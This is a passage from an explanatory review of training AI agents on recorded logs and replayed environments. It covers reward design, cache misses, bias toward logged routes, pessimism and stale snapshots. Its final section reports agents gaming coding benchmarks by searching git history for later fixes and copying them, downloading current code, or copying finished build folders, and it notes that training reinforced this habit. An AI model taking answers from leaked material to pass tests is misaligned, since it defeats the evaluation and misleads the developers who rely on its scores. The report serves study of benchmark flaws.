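The system then scores the whole run by adding its average closeness to the expert, its length as a share of the expert's, and a bonus for completing the task. It penalises the invalid step and adjusts the rewards of the valid steps before it so that the penalty and rewards add up to this score. A good start therefore earns credit even if the run later fails. With a single reward for success at the end, every step of that run would count as equally bad.

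The resulting agent completed 33.7% of AndroidWorld tasks, averaged over four training runs on 15,000 recordings. UI-S1 completed 34.0% with the same base model, but the two teams used different data, so we can't tell from these scores whether patching or cutting is better. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version that differed mainly in using ordinary GRPO rewards. Its reward collapsed after about 600 training steps, while SOLAR-RL's continued to rise and then levelled off, which supports SOLAR-RL's way of distributing rewards.

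Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't encounter anything absent from the recordings, such as an unexpected pop-up, a screen that shifts because the app responds slowly, or a rare sequence of steps in one app. Their current method also needs the expert's action at every step to judge validity. They suggest that a trained model could make this judgement instead, but warn that the agent might learn to exploit the model's errors.

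### Supervising only the next action

Another approach is to end each exercise before it needs a response from the environment. This approach uses distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's choices. The teacher can give its probabilities for every token (a word or word fragment) the student writes, which is far more informative than one reward at the end of a run. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student acts in a live environment and the teacher scores the student's output. This trains the student on the situations it reaches itself, but every update needs fresh runs in the live environment.

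*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the live environment with recordings of the teacher. Its method, ReOPD, picks a step in a recorded run and shows the student the prefix, which is everything up to that point, including the teacher's actions and the responses to them. The student then writes its own next action, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. ReOPD never executes that action, so it doesn't need the environment's response, which the log may not contain.

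In the refund case, the student might ask for a photo after the order lookup and policy check. UI-S1 would mark this as a mismatch. With ReOPD, the result would depend on how likely the teacher was to write the same request, even though the teacher issued a refund in the log. The student can therefore learn from more than the one logged action. But neither model has access to what the customer would have sent, and if the teacher rarely asks for photos, the student will learn not to ask either.

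Using the teacher's prefixes involves a trade-off. When the student works alone, it will reach situations that follow from its own earlier actions, and a strong teacher's recordings may contain few of them. The student's own runs would be more relevant, but they can lead to situations the teacher would never have got into, where its advice may be poor. Liao and colleagues bound the difference between the ideal training objective and the one they use. For each step, it is at most

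2B × TV + E

Here B is the largest possible loss against the ideal advice. TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of histories the student would reach and the distribution used in training. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap. E is the average error from using the teacher's advice in place of the ideal advice. The overall bound is the sum over all steps. Training on the student's live runs makes TV zero but may increase E, while training on the teacher's prefixes keeps E small but leaves TV large.

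The mismatch grows with each step. The exact correction is an importance weight like those in the previous section. For each earlier step, it divides the student's probability of the teacher's action by the teacher's, then multiplies these ratios together. The student is usually less likely than the teacher to choose what the teacher chose, so the product shrinks as the prefix gets longer, and it varies a lot between runs. Liao and colleagues therefore use a simpler schedule instead, picking step t with probability proportional to κᵗ, where κ = 0.6. For a run of four steps, the chances are about 46%, 28%, 17% and 10%. In a longer run, the system picks the tenth step about 1% as often as the first.

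The tests of ReOPD used mathematics problems with a Python tool and questions that require searching Wikipedia. All the models are from the Qwen3 family, and the table gives their sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Task | Teacher | Student | Average score with live OPD | Average score with ReOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4B | 4B | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 4B | 51.0 | 53.7 |
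| Mathematics | 30B | 4B | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 8B | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Search | 4B | 4B | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Search | 8B | 4B | 39.1 | 39.0 |

ReOPD did as well as live training on search and slightly better on mathematics. It made no tool calls while training the student, and each run was at least four times faster than live training. It also did much better than imitating the same teacher's recordings, which gave a mathematics score of 46.1 with the 4B teacher. Letting the student write its own next action therefore helps a great deal, even if that action is never executed.

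Liao and colleagues argue that replay works better when the student is much weaker than the teacher, because the teacher's advice on the student's own runs is then less reliable. The evidence is mixed. The strongest teacher, with 30B parameters, produced a smaller gain for the 4B student (1.4 points) than the other two did. A more direct test, which held the 8B teacher's advice fixed, fits the argument better. Prefixes from larger or stronger models produced worse students than prefixes from the teacher's own model. Good behaviour in the prefix apparently matters less than whether the prefix resembles the teacher's own runs.

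These tasks suit the method because the prefixes stayed fairly short, with at most 16 tool calls on a mathematics problem and 4 on a search question, and because neither Python nor Wikipedia reacts to the agent the way a customer would. The weight on early steps could be a bigger problem in a run of 50 steps, where the important decisions may come late.

### Cache misses

Agents that search the web usually train on a store of earlier requests and responses. Because an agent writes its queries in free text, their wording will often not match any stored request. The training system then has to handle a cache miss in the middle of a run that may otherwise be going well.

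The simplest response is to return an error, as DynamicMCPBench does. The error is misleading, because a real search engine would almost always have returned something. The agent also can't tell whether its query was bad or just missing from the store.

*MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares each new request with all the stored ones using cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are when represented as lists of numbers. If the closest stored request scores above 0.75, the agent gets the response stored with that request. Otherwise it gets a tool error. The stored requests and responses came from the searches used to build the training questions and from early training runs.

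Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on six benchmarks. Its average accuracy rose from 36.58% to 46.34%, while a model trained on the same questions with live tools reached 48.66%, so replay preserved about four-fifths of the gain. Replay also beat live training on two older sets of questions, which produced an average of 44.06%, so here the choice of questions mattered about as much as live access. Compared with live training on the same questions, replay did slightly better on one benchmark but got 27 questions right on the researchers' own 178-question test, against 37 with live tools.

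Good coverage probably explains much of the result. The store held the searches that had produced the training questions, so a sensible query was likely to resemble a stored search. A store from another source might produce many more errors.

Returning the closest match assumes that similar requests have similar answers. This is often true for a web search, because "tallest building in Chicago" and "Chicago's tallest building" should bring up the same pages. The assumption is dangerous for a database, because requests for orders 10417 and 10418 differ by only one digit, and the wrong match would give the shop's agent another customer's purchase with no sign of an error.

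*CacheRL* (2026) never returns an error. It looks first for an exact match, which it finds for half of all calls, and then for a similar call. If both fail, it returns any stored result from the same tool. This keeps every run going, but the last step can return a response unrelated to the agent's request. *CacheRL* acknowledges that this adds noise and adjusts its reward to allow for it. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) instead has a model write a response based on the eight most similar stored calls, and keeps these emulated responses out of the main store.

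### Calling the real system on a miss

The training system can also send requests to the live service. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) standardizes the format of each request and accepts only an exact match with a stored request. If there is a match, the system returns the stored response at once. Otherwise, it sends the request to the live search engine, which almost completely closes the counterfactual gap because the agent gets the response to its own query. Stored responses can be out of date, so the developers refresh them periodically.

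Running new requests against the live tool brings back some of the expense and delay that replay was meant to avoid, though only for those requests. It also works only when the call does no harm, so it suits a search query but not a refund.

Live calls can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Liu and colleagues give the agent a chance to correct faulty calls, and drop runs that exceed limits on time or total length, so that a slow search engine doesn't count against the agent. With these measures, the agent averaged 55.97% on eight benchmarks, compared with 51.10% without them. Dropping runs with cache misses in the same way would leave an unrepresentative set of runs if misses are more common in certain situations, as with the angry customers in the previous section.

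When tools can change something, the correct response to a request depends on the calls before it. If the shop's agent looks up an order before and after a refund, the requests are identical but the correct responses differ. *TVCACHE* (2026) therefore matches the entire sequence of tool calls so far. On a miss, it finds the longest stored sequence that matches the start of the run. If it has a saved copy of the sandbox (an isolated test system) from that point, it carries out the remaining calls there. Otherwise, it starts a new sandbox and repeats the whole sequence. The agent gets a computed response to its own action, provided the saved copy is complete and the calls give the same results when repeated. The AppWorld case shows how a saved copy can miss a hidden detail, such as a list of cancelled login tokens.

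| Rule at the first off-log action | Used by | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the run | Lu and colleagues (with no patches left), Zhou and colleagues | Only actions close to the logged one are worth pursuing | Other good routes count as errors, and later steps get little practice |
| Insert the logged action and continue | Lu and colleagues | Practice from the expert's next state is useful to the agent | The history contains choices the agent did not make, and it never practises recovery |
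| Assess the next action without carrying it out | Liao and colleagues | The teacher's preferences are a good guide at that point | The student learns nothing about actual results, and late prefixes may not resemble its own runs |
| Return an error | DynamicMCPBench, Peng and colleagues (if no stored request is close) | The agent can do without the missing response | A good request looks like a bad one |
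| Return a stored response to another request | Peng and colleagues, *CacheRL* | Similar requests have similar answers | The agent gets a believable answer to the wrong question |
| Have a model write a response | *GroupTravelBench* | Similar stored calls contain enough information | The response may include invented details |
| Call the live service | Liu and colleagues | The call is harmless and the service is available | Calls cost time and money, and fresh responses may conflict with stored ones |
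| Run the action in a sandbox | *TVCACHE* | The sandbox can reproduce everything that affects the result | Hidden state or chance can change the response, and people can't be restored from a copy |

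## How does replay training push an agent to stay on the logged path?

A replayed environment can confirm success only on routes in its log. If the training system gives every other route a low score, reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to take the logged route, whether or not it is the best one. The agent's score in replay can then rise while its success in the live environment falls. But an agent that strays from the log may choose actions that look good only because nobody has tested them, so some pressure to stay close to the log is useful.

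### How a better route loses

Suppose an operator immediately refunded a broken lamp and the case ended well. Suppose also that immediate refunds end well in 60% of such cases, while asking for a photo first would end well in 90%. The log contains no photo request, so the replay gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that follows the logged route and 0 to every attempt that asks for a photo.

The agent makes eight attempts, four on each route. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. GRPO uses these to compute a score called the advantage, which is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for each immediate refund and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for each photo request. Training therefore makes refunds more likely and photo requests less likely. With real customers, training would on average have the opposite effect, with advantages of about −0.35 for refunds and +0.35 for photo requests.

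If a share p of the attempts follows the logged route, each of those attempts gets an advantage of √((1 − p) / p), and each attempt on the other route gets −√(p / (1 − p)). The average replay reward is p, and the true success rate is 0.9 − 0.3p.

| Attempts on the logged route | Advantage of the logged route | Advantage of the other route | Average replay reward | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
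| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.25 | 82.5% |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.75 | 67.5% |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.88 | 63.8% |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | (no attempts) | 1.00 | 60% |

Every group that contains both photo requests and logged-route attempts pushes the agent towards the logged route, even if the agent mostly asks for photos at first. The rarer photo requests become, the more heavily training penalises each one. When all eight attempts follow the logged route, the advantages are zero, so the group does nothing to make photo requests more likely again. An agent that takes the logged route 95% of the time produces such a group about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸).

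A small reward for off-log actions doesn't help. If a photo request earned 0.1, as a mismatched action does in UI-S1, the average would be 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.45, so the advantages would still be +1 and −1. To change the direction of the update, the reward would have to depend on whether the off-log action was good.

This example assumes the unlogged route is better. A weak agent's off-log actions are mostly mistakes, so the same pressure to stay on the logged path improves it. That is probably why UI-S1 and similar methods raise live success. The harm grows as the agent gets better at finding its own good routes.

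### Valid actions that count as errors

*GUI-Libra* describes rewards based on a single demonstrated action as partially verifiable. An action that matches the demonstration is valid, but one that differs from it may be valid too.

Such mismatches are easy to find in agents that operate screens. *SecAgent* (2026) notes that many steps in its benchmark of Chinese phone apps allow several valid actions, such as submitting a search by tapping the search button or by choosing a suggestion. In *HalluClear* (2026), experts reviewed actions that automatic matching had flagged as errors and judged some of them correct. In some cases, the agent had clicked an icon when the reference was the text next to it, although both did the same thing. In others, a multiple-choice question had several acceptable answers, but the reference contained only one.

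Tests that check the outcome of a whole task can have the same fault. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers reviewed an agent's runs on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. One found 37 successful runs that the test scripts had marked as failures, the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. In one of these runs, the agent had finished the task with typed commands instead of the mouse and menus. Neither researcher found a failed run that the scripts had marked as a success.

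Developers still train agents on single references. In *MAGA* (2026), a click gets full credit during training only if its distance from the reference point is within 7% of the screen's shorter side. This allows for small differences in aim, but not a different choice of button.

*GUI-Libra* relates match rates to live performance by proving a lower bound on an agent's live success rate:

1 − H × C × (1 − M − V)

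H is the maximum number of steps. M is the average probability that the agent takes the demonstrated action in recorded situations, and V is the average probability that it takes another valid action. The bracket is therefore the probability of an invalid action. C is the largest ratio between how often the agent reaches a situation and how often that situation appears in the recordings. The proof assumes that a run fails only if it contains an invalid action, and that the agent never reaches a situation outside the recordings.

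In a ten-step task with C = 1, an agent with M = 0.90 and V = 0.08 succeeds at least 80% of the time. If training raises M to 0.95 but eliminates the valid alternatives, so that V = 0, the agent matches the demonstrations more often, but the lower bound on its success rate drops to 50%. Its actual success rate could be higher.

Some developers add more references. *OpenCUA* (2025) lists several acceptable actions for each step of its offline benchmark. *ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone agents for older adults, merges several people's recordings of a task into one graph and accepts any recorded route to the end. Both mark fewer valid actions as errors, but a valid route that no annotator thought of or recorded still fails.

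### Rewards for resembling the logged result

Another kind of reward compares the agent's finished work with the logged result. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to fix bugs using the public history of software projects. The model receives a bug report and the relevant code, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. An incorrectly formatted answer earns −1. Otherwise the reward, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the patch's text is to the text of the patch the developers accepted. Calculating the reward doesn't require running code, so the method also works for projects that are difficult to set up.

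Given the right files and one attempt per bug, the trained model fixed 34.8% of the bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A version trained to imitate example solutions fixed 29.6%, and the original model managed 16.6% even with a vote over 20 attempts. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the developers' patch and 0 for anything else. The model almost never produced an exact copy, so it had little to learn from and made worse repairs.

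Wei and colleagues acknowledge that comparing text may discourage the model from exploring patches that work equally well but look different. For example, a patch that makes a function return early when a list is empty could fix the same bug as one that adds a check inside the loop, yet share little text with it. Conversely, a copy of the developers' patch with "<" in place of "≤" would score close to 1 but might not work.

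Later results fit this concern. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), text similarity was unreliable below 0.5, where a different but correct solution would often score. Training worked better when a language model judged how similar the patches were in meaning. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), a text-matching reward reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning.

### Replaying old searches

Two systems from 2026 replay old searches to improve a short search program, without changing any model's weights. Each log is a tree with several branches, so the replay can compare different choices, but it cannot extend a branch beyond where the original search stopped.

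*Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses problems such as making code for graphics processors run faster. A language model writes an attempt and an evaluator scores it. The model can then build on that attempt or start a new branch. A search program decides which attempts to continue, how many to run in parallel and when to stop.

After each live round, a model writes three new versions of the search program. The system replays these and the current version on every tree collected so far. When a version chooses to continue an attempt, the replay reveals the next recorded attempt on that branch and its score. The version with the best average result controls the next live round.

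The replay measures quality as

quality = best score the program has uncovered / best score in the tree

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A program earns more if it reaches high quality after fewer attempts, and loses some reward if it runs attempts one after another instead of in parallel. For example, a program that always needs 40 of a tree's 100 attempts to find the best score gets 0.6 before that deduction. If it needs only ten, it gets 0.9.

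The replay can't produce a discovery better than anything in the tree, and such a discovery wouldn't increase the reward even if it could. Suppose the old program abandoned a branch one attempt before a breakthrough. A new program that would have continued gets no credit, because the branch ends where the old program stopped.

The learned search programs still did well in live use. Zheng and colleagues compared them with a program that stayed the same. On two of four GPU tasks, the learned programs matched its results with 2.43 and 1.79 times fewer attempts. On the other two, they reached 2.09 and 1.44 times its performance with a similar number of attempts.

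Other results were mixed. In a statistics task, the learned program cut the average running time of the resulting code from 3,587 to 2,931 milliseconds and needed 317 attempts instead of 550. The whole speedup came from one dataset, and the code was slower on the other five. With a different language model, the code was faster on five of the six. On three mathematics problems, the learned program did better on one, equally well on another and slightly worse on the third.

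Zheng and colleagues also tested replaying less of the log. On one GPU task, replaying all earlier trees gave a performance score of 1.90, while replaying only the latest tree gave 1.59. They suggest that fitting the program to a single tree makes it explore too conservatively. But the version with the full history made 786 attempts and the other made 430, so the extra attempts may explain some of the difference. The two explanations overlap, because a program that learned to be too cautious would also stop earlier.

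Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-COP*, use a similar method for problems such as finding a short route through many cities. Their search program makes one choice at a time, and its replay reward is

reward = average of the five best scores uncovered − λ × number of steps

Each step carries a penalty of λ, even when the program tries to extend a branch that has no more recorded attempts. The first live round follows a fixed plan of six branches with four attempts each. A program that requests a fifth attempt on a branch while replaying that tree incurs the penalty and gets no new result, although in a live search the fifth attempt might have been the best.

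By default, λ is 0.00001, so this pressure is weak. Even for the maximum of 48 replay steps, the penalty is only 0.00048. In one live round of a packing task, a learned program extended a branch to eight attempts, twice the length in the original plan, and that branch produced the best solution program of the whole run. When Xu and colleagues made λ a hundred times larger, the search programs used 44% fewer steps and the final score on the development problems fell slightly, from 0.75451 to 0.75209. Since the penalty applies to every step, we can't tell how much of the change came from the unanswerable requests.

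The learned programs beat the fixed plan, which always used 240 steps, on all five problems. The table gives results with the language model GPT-6-Luna, and lower numbers are better.

| Problem | Measure | Fixed plan | Learned program | Steps used by the learned program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route through cities | Extra length compared with a specialised solver | 17.65% | 11.60% | 207 |
| Filling a knapsack (500 items) | Value lost compared with the optimum | 0.010% | 0.000% | 198 |
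| Packing items as they arrive | Extra bins above the theoretical minimum | 2.112% | 1.199% | 138 |
| Factory scheduling | Extra time compared with a reference schedule | 0.194% | 0.041% | 176 |
| Packing rectangles | Extra bins compared with a published method, over 500 problems | 25.7 | 17.7 | About 190 |

Replay contributed to these gains, since on the rectangle task a version that wrote new search programs without testing them in replay did only about as well as the fixed plan. A search program can apply a general rule, such as continuing a branch that has recently improved, beyond the end of the recorded branches. Both systems also return to live search after every update, which adds new branches to the log. An agent that trains on a fixed set of recordings never gets new branches.

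### What the agent doesn't practise

Like Lu and colleagues, *GUI-Reflection* (2025) warns that agents trained on mostly error-free recordings learn little about noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from mistakes. The researchers collected failed runs from 12 computer-using agents and had experts identify the step that caused each failure. They then replayed each run up to the mistake, or one, three or five steps beyond it, and let an agent take over. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over right after the mistake, but only 33.5% when it took over five steps later. It detected the mistake immediately in 65.4% of cases, compared with 5.9% for GUI-Owl-7B, a smaller agent.

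Bu and colleagues also compared these failures with the errors in three training datasets. Most of the dataset errors were simple slips that were immediately obvious, such as a misplaced click. The agents' failures often came from bad plans or misjudging their progress, and could take several steps to become visible. These were also the hardest errors to recover from.

Some agents in this test learned from more than recordings, so the results don't show how much of the weakness comes from replay. A comparison of two agents of the same size gives some support for the idea that replay contributes. RoTS-7B, which Bu and colleagues trained on recovery examples collected on running computer systems, did 38% worse when it took control five steps after the mistake instead of immediately. OpenCUA-7B, trained on recorded human work, did 53% worse. Their training data also differed in other ways.

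There seems to be little direct evidence about asking questions, but the same reasoning applies. If the shop's operator issued a refund without asking for a photo, a reward for matching the log counts asking as an error, even if the operator was lucky. A log in which operators ask can teach the agent to ask in similar cases, but matching alone gives it no practice at deciding whether the answer is worth the delay.

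Stopping also depends on what the log contains. If it includes only successful runs, declaring the task impossible is never the right action. Matching can also reject a sensible refusal because of its form. The evaluation in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) therefore also counts it as stopping when an agent explains why it can't continue, or calls the user, instead of choosing the official "terminate" action. It identifies these responses by phrases such as "not possible". Search programs like those of Xu and colleagues may instead learn to stop too early, because they are penalized for every step and can't find anything beyond the recorded tree.

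### When it helps to stay near the log

The strongest reason to stay near the log comes from methods that learn a value for each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then continues well. To calculate this value, the algorithm assumes that the agent's next action will be the one with the highest estimated value. Among many untested actions, the highest estimate is often too high by chance.

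Suppose immediate refunds are worth 0.6, and plenty of logs confirm it. Ten other actions never appear in the logs. Each is really worth 0.4, but its estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.65, so the algorithm will often prefer an action worth 0.4 to one worth 0.6.

In the live environment, an agent that overestimates an action would try it, get a poor result and lower the estimate. Overestimates can be useful there because they encourage exploration, as *A Tutorial* (2025) points out. But an agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets this correction, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named the problem extrapolation error in 2019.

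The usual remedy is pessimism:

cautious value = estimated value − penalty

The penalty is larger for actions with less data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how conservative Q-learning (CQL, 2020) builds this caution into training by lowering the values of actions outside the data and keeping those of logged actions high. MOReL, also from 2020, learns a model of the environment and ends the run with a low reward when the agent steps into a poorly covered situation. This is similar to ending a replay at the first mismatch.

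A penalty of 0.5 for unlogged actions lowers the overestimated action's estimated value from 0.65 to 0.15, so the agent correctly stays with the refund. But if the agent correctly estimates the value of a photo request at 0.9, the penalty lowers that estimate to 0.4, and the agent rejects that action too. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimistic methods avoid poorly covered actions even if those actions have a high true value.

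Pessimism protects the agent if mistakes are serious and the log contains some good choices, even rare ones. Suppose one operator in twenty always asks for a photo, and operators get tickets at random. A log of 4,000 tickets then has about 200 photo requests, enough to estimate their 90% success rate to within about four percentage points. The penalty for photo requests can therefore be small, and a pessimistic method will choose them over refunds. A reward for matching each ticket's logged action would steer the agent away from photo requests, because they would match on only 5% of tickets.

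If no operator ever asks for a photo, the penalty for asking stays high however many tickets the shop collects, so a pessimistic agent repeats the operators' mistake. An agent trained by matching can repeat the mistake even when the log contains evidence against it. In the first example, matching scored the logged route as if it always worked, though the route failed 40% of the time. A pessimistic method would have learned about those failures from the other tickets.

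For language-model agents, developers often use a KL penalty, which grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of a reference model. *GUI-Libra* uses the model after imitation training as the reference, so the penalty keeps the agent close to what it learned from the demonstrations. The paper trains a 3-billion-parameter model with several penalty strengths and tests it on AndroidWorld.

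| Strength of the KL penalty | Tasks completed on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 20.0% |

The agent trained with a weak penalty did best, but it completed only four more of the 115 tasks than the agent trained with no penalty. All four versions did much better than the model before reinforcement learning, which completed 13.0%, so training on single references can still greatly improve a weak agent.

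The replay reward rose by about the same amount with or without the penalty, but without it, live success declined as training continued and the agent's choices became less varied. Offline scores also correlated more strongly with live success when the penalty was used (0.89, compared with 0.63 without it). The researchers saw no such decline when they trained models to locate one named item on a screen, even without a penalty. A mismatch with the log in that task is a real error, which supports the view that valid alternatives to the logged action cause much of the problem.

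But *GUI-Libra* also proves that a KL limit restricts how much probability the agent can move from the demonstrated action to valid alternatives. Some of the improvement in prediction may therefore come from the agent being less likely to take other good routes.

*GUI-Libra* also reduces the penalty for mismatches when few attempts in a group match the demonstration. For its 4-billion-parameter model, it multiplies negative advantages by 0.5 + 1.5p, capped at 1, where p is the share of attempts that match. This raised success on AndroidWorld from 39.1% to 42.6%, again a gain of four tasks, and on a web benchmark from 22.2% to 24.4%. The best settings varied between models. In the refund example, half the attempts match, so the multiplier is 1 and the agent still drifts towards the immediate refund.

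## What does an agent learn from a recorded world that is out of date or cannot react?

An agent that trains on a stale snapshot can learn outdated facts and layouts. If the snapshot doesn't register the agent's actions, correct ones can appear to fail. If it contains information from after the logged moment, the agent can learn to look up the answer instead of working it out. There is good evidence of this last problem, and driving simulators show what happens when recorded participants can't react. It is much less clear how much harm staleness does on its own.

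### Three faults in a snapshot

Suppose a shop records its website in March, later cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, and an agent trains on the March copy in December. If the task and its reward also date from March, training rewards the agent for accepting a return on day 45, which the shop would now refuse. If someone wrote the task in December, the agent may get no reward for reading the March page correctly. Kar and colleagues met a similar mismatch while collecting successful runs for imitation training, and they list changed task criteria among the website problems that made runs fail.

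*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how quickly web pages change. The researchers searched Google for pages from before a cutoff date and checked whether they contained later information. With cutoffs in 2021, 46% of the pages did, compared with 27% for cutoffs in 2025. One was a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 and now lists launches up to 2023, so a copy saved in 2021 would lack two years of them. All these pages came from searches on forecasting questions, and the rates may be quite different for a shop's product pages.

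Even an up-to-date snapshot may not reflect the agent's own changes. If the agent puts a lamp in its basket and opens the basket page, a store of cached responses returns the page from the recorded visit. That page is empty if the recorded visitor opened it before adding anything. If the visitor opened it after adding a lamp, the page shows the lamp even to an agent that never added one. Some sites avoid this problem because they keep the basket in the browser, using code that still runs during replay. But Kar and colleagues cite tasks that depend on saved changes as an example of what is difficult to support with caching alone.

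The clearest cases of later information come from coding tasks. Developers build many of these from bugs that have since been fixed, and the agent's copy of the project sometimes still contains the fix.

### How Weblica records a website

Weblica, a system by Kar and colleagues, uses stored replies in place of the live site. The browser still runs the site's own code during replay, so menus open and tabs switch.

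An agent built on the model Qwen3-VL-32B first browses the live site. Weblica then replays the session and compares each cache miss with similar requests in the recording to see which parts changed, such as timestamps and session tokens. It uses these differences to make rules about what to ignore on that site. If a request still doesn't match, Weblica tries looser matches in stages. It also makes up replies to requests that don't affect the task, such as those that collect visitor statistics.

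The final check is a playback with no network access, because the live site could otherwise fill gaps in the recording unnoticed. Kar and colleagues kept a session only if the agent completed its task offline. That left 15,600 environments with their tasks, from a pool covering 146,000 websites. They sampled 10,000 of these tasks for training.

### Which tasks survive the check

This check is useful because if a recording lacks something that a task requires, every attempt fails and the training algorithm has nothing to compare. But the check also selects tasks that the recording already supports.

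Suppose 100 recorded tasks consist of 60 look-ups, such as finding a price, and 40 tasks that change something, such as filling a basket. If replay works for 50 of the look-ups and 10 of the others, look-ups make up 83% of the usable tasks, up from 60%. The agent then gets little practice at the tasks that replay handles worst, and a high success rate on the recordings doesn't reveal this.

Qwen3-VL-32B could also already do the surviving tasks by at least one route, but the recording may not support other routes. For example, if the recording agent found a product through the menu, an agent in training that uses the search box may need responses that weren't recorded.

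Kar and colleagues apply a second filter during training. GPT-4o judges each run as correct, incorrect or a website failure, and they discard the website failures. According to the judge's instructions, one sign of a website failure is that the agent acts correctly but the page doesn't change as expected, as would happen with an unresponsive basket. Discarding such runs avoids penalising the agent for a fault in the recording, but the agent also learns nothing from them. If the judge marks such a run as incorrect instead, training makes a correct action less likely. The judge agreed with human evaluators in 88% of cases overall, but that figure doesn't measure how well it recognises this fault.

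### Recorded and synthetic websites compared

Kar and colleagues also had a coding agent write new websites with their own tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only recorded sites or only synthetic sites, and compared the results on three benchmarks of live websites.

| Benchmark | Base model | Recorded sites only | Synthetic sites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (varied websites) | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
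| WebTailBench (less common tasks) | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| DeepShop (online shopping) | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |

Average success rose from 24.8% to 33.8% with training on recorded sites and to 35.6% with training on synthetic ones, so the gain from recorded sites was about four-fifths as large. Agents can evidently learn skills that work on live sites by training on static copies. Some of the improvement probably comes from earlier imitation training on 51,700 successful runs, which the base model didn't have.

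The synthetic sites did better on two benchmarks. The 1.6-point difference on DeepShop is too small to mean much, because results there varied by about 1.7 points between repeated experiments. Staleness may explain some of the synthetic sites' lead elsewhere, but the two conditions also differ in other ways:

- Kar and colleagues chose the skills that the synthetic sites practise by studying runs on Online-Mind2Web's own tasks. That benchmark is also where the synthetic sites had their largest lead.
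- The synthetic sites remember changes during a session, such as items in a basket.
- A coding agent wrote at least ten tasks of varying difficulty for each synthetic site. The tasks for recorded sites came from an existing collection and had to survive the offline check.
- The recorded tasks came from a more varied pool, with 15,600 environments compared with 2,560 synthetic training sites. This should have favoured the recordings.

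The contents of the synthetic condition are also not entirely clear, because its scores are identical to those of the main Weblica model, which Kar and colleagues describe elsewhere as trained on both kinds of site.

A developer could isolate the effect of staleness by recording the same sites twice, a year apart, training one agent on each recording, and testing both on the live sites. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the 3.9-point difference on Online-Mind2Web comes from old pages rather than from unresponsive pages or the choice of tasks.

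### When the snapshot contains the answer

To make a coding task from a real bug, a developer restores the software project to its state just before the fix and rewards the agent if its repair passes the tests. Git stores a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. If the restored copy still contains the later commits, it also contains the fix.

Agents do find these fixes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the history of Django, a web framework. It found a commit that fixed the bug, noted that the fix was "not yet in this codebase", and copied it, including its explanatory comments.

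Training can strengthen an agent's habit of looking for later commits. Researchers at Xiaomi trained the model Qwen3-32B on project copies that still contained such commits (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). As training went on, the model made more use of commands that could reveal them, such as "git log --all". The researchers counted attempts, so the result doesn't show how many rewards came from copied fixes.

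In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 bugs to fix, once with the later commits in place and once with them removed. No model did better with the commits removed. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell by 8.0 percentage points (24 bugs), Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

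An agent may read the history without trying to cheat. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that was working on a bug that had come back and searched the history for the original fix, as a human developer would. On a live project, such a search can find useful background, but not a repair that nobody has written yet. Training on the snapshot therefore teaches the agent to rely on finding a fix that won't be there.

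Even when later commits are removed, an agent may find the answer elsewhere. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) removes them but also describes agents trying to download the current version of a project from the internet. *Maco-RL* (2026) removed build folders and duplicate source folders after models copied finished code from them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) concludes that cleaning the starting environment can't be enough, because much depends on how the agent chooses to gather information, so it also monitors what agents do during a run.

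Forecasting has the same problem. Developers often test forecasting agents on past questions and use a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib and colleagues checked this method on 393 questions. Google returned at least one page with strong evidence about the outcome for 71% of them, and at least one page that gave the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

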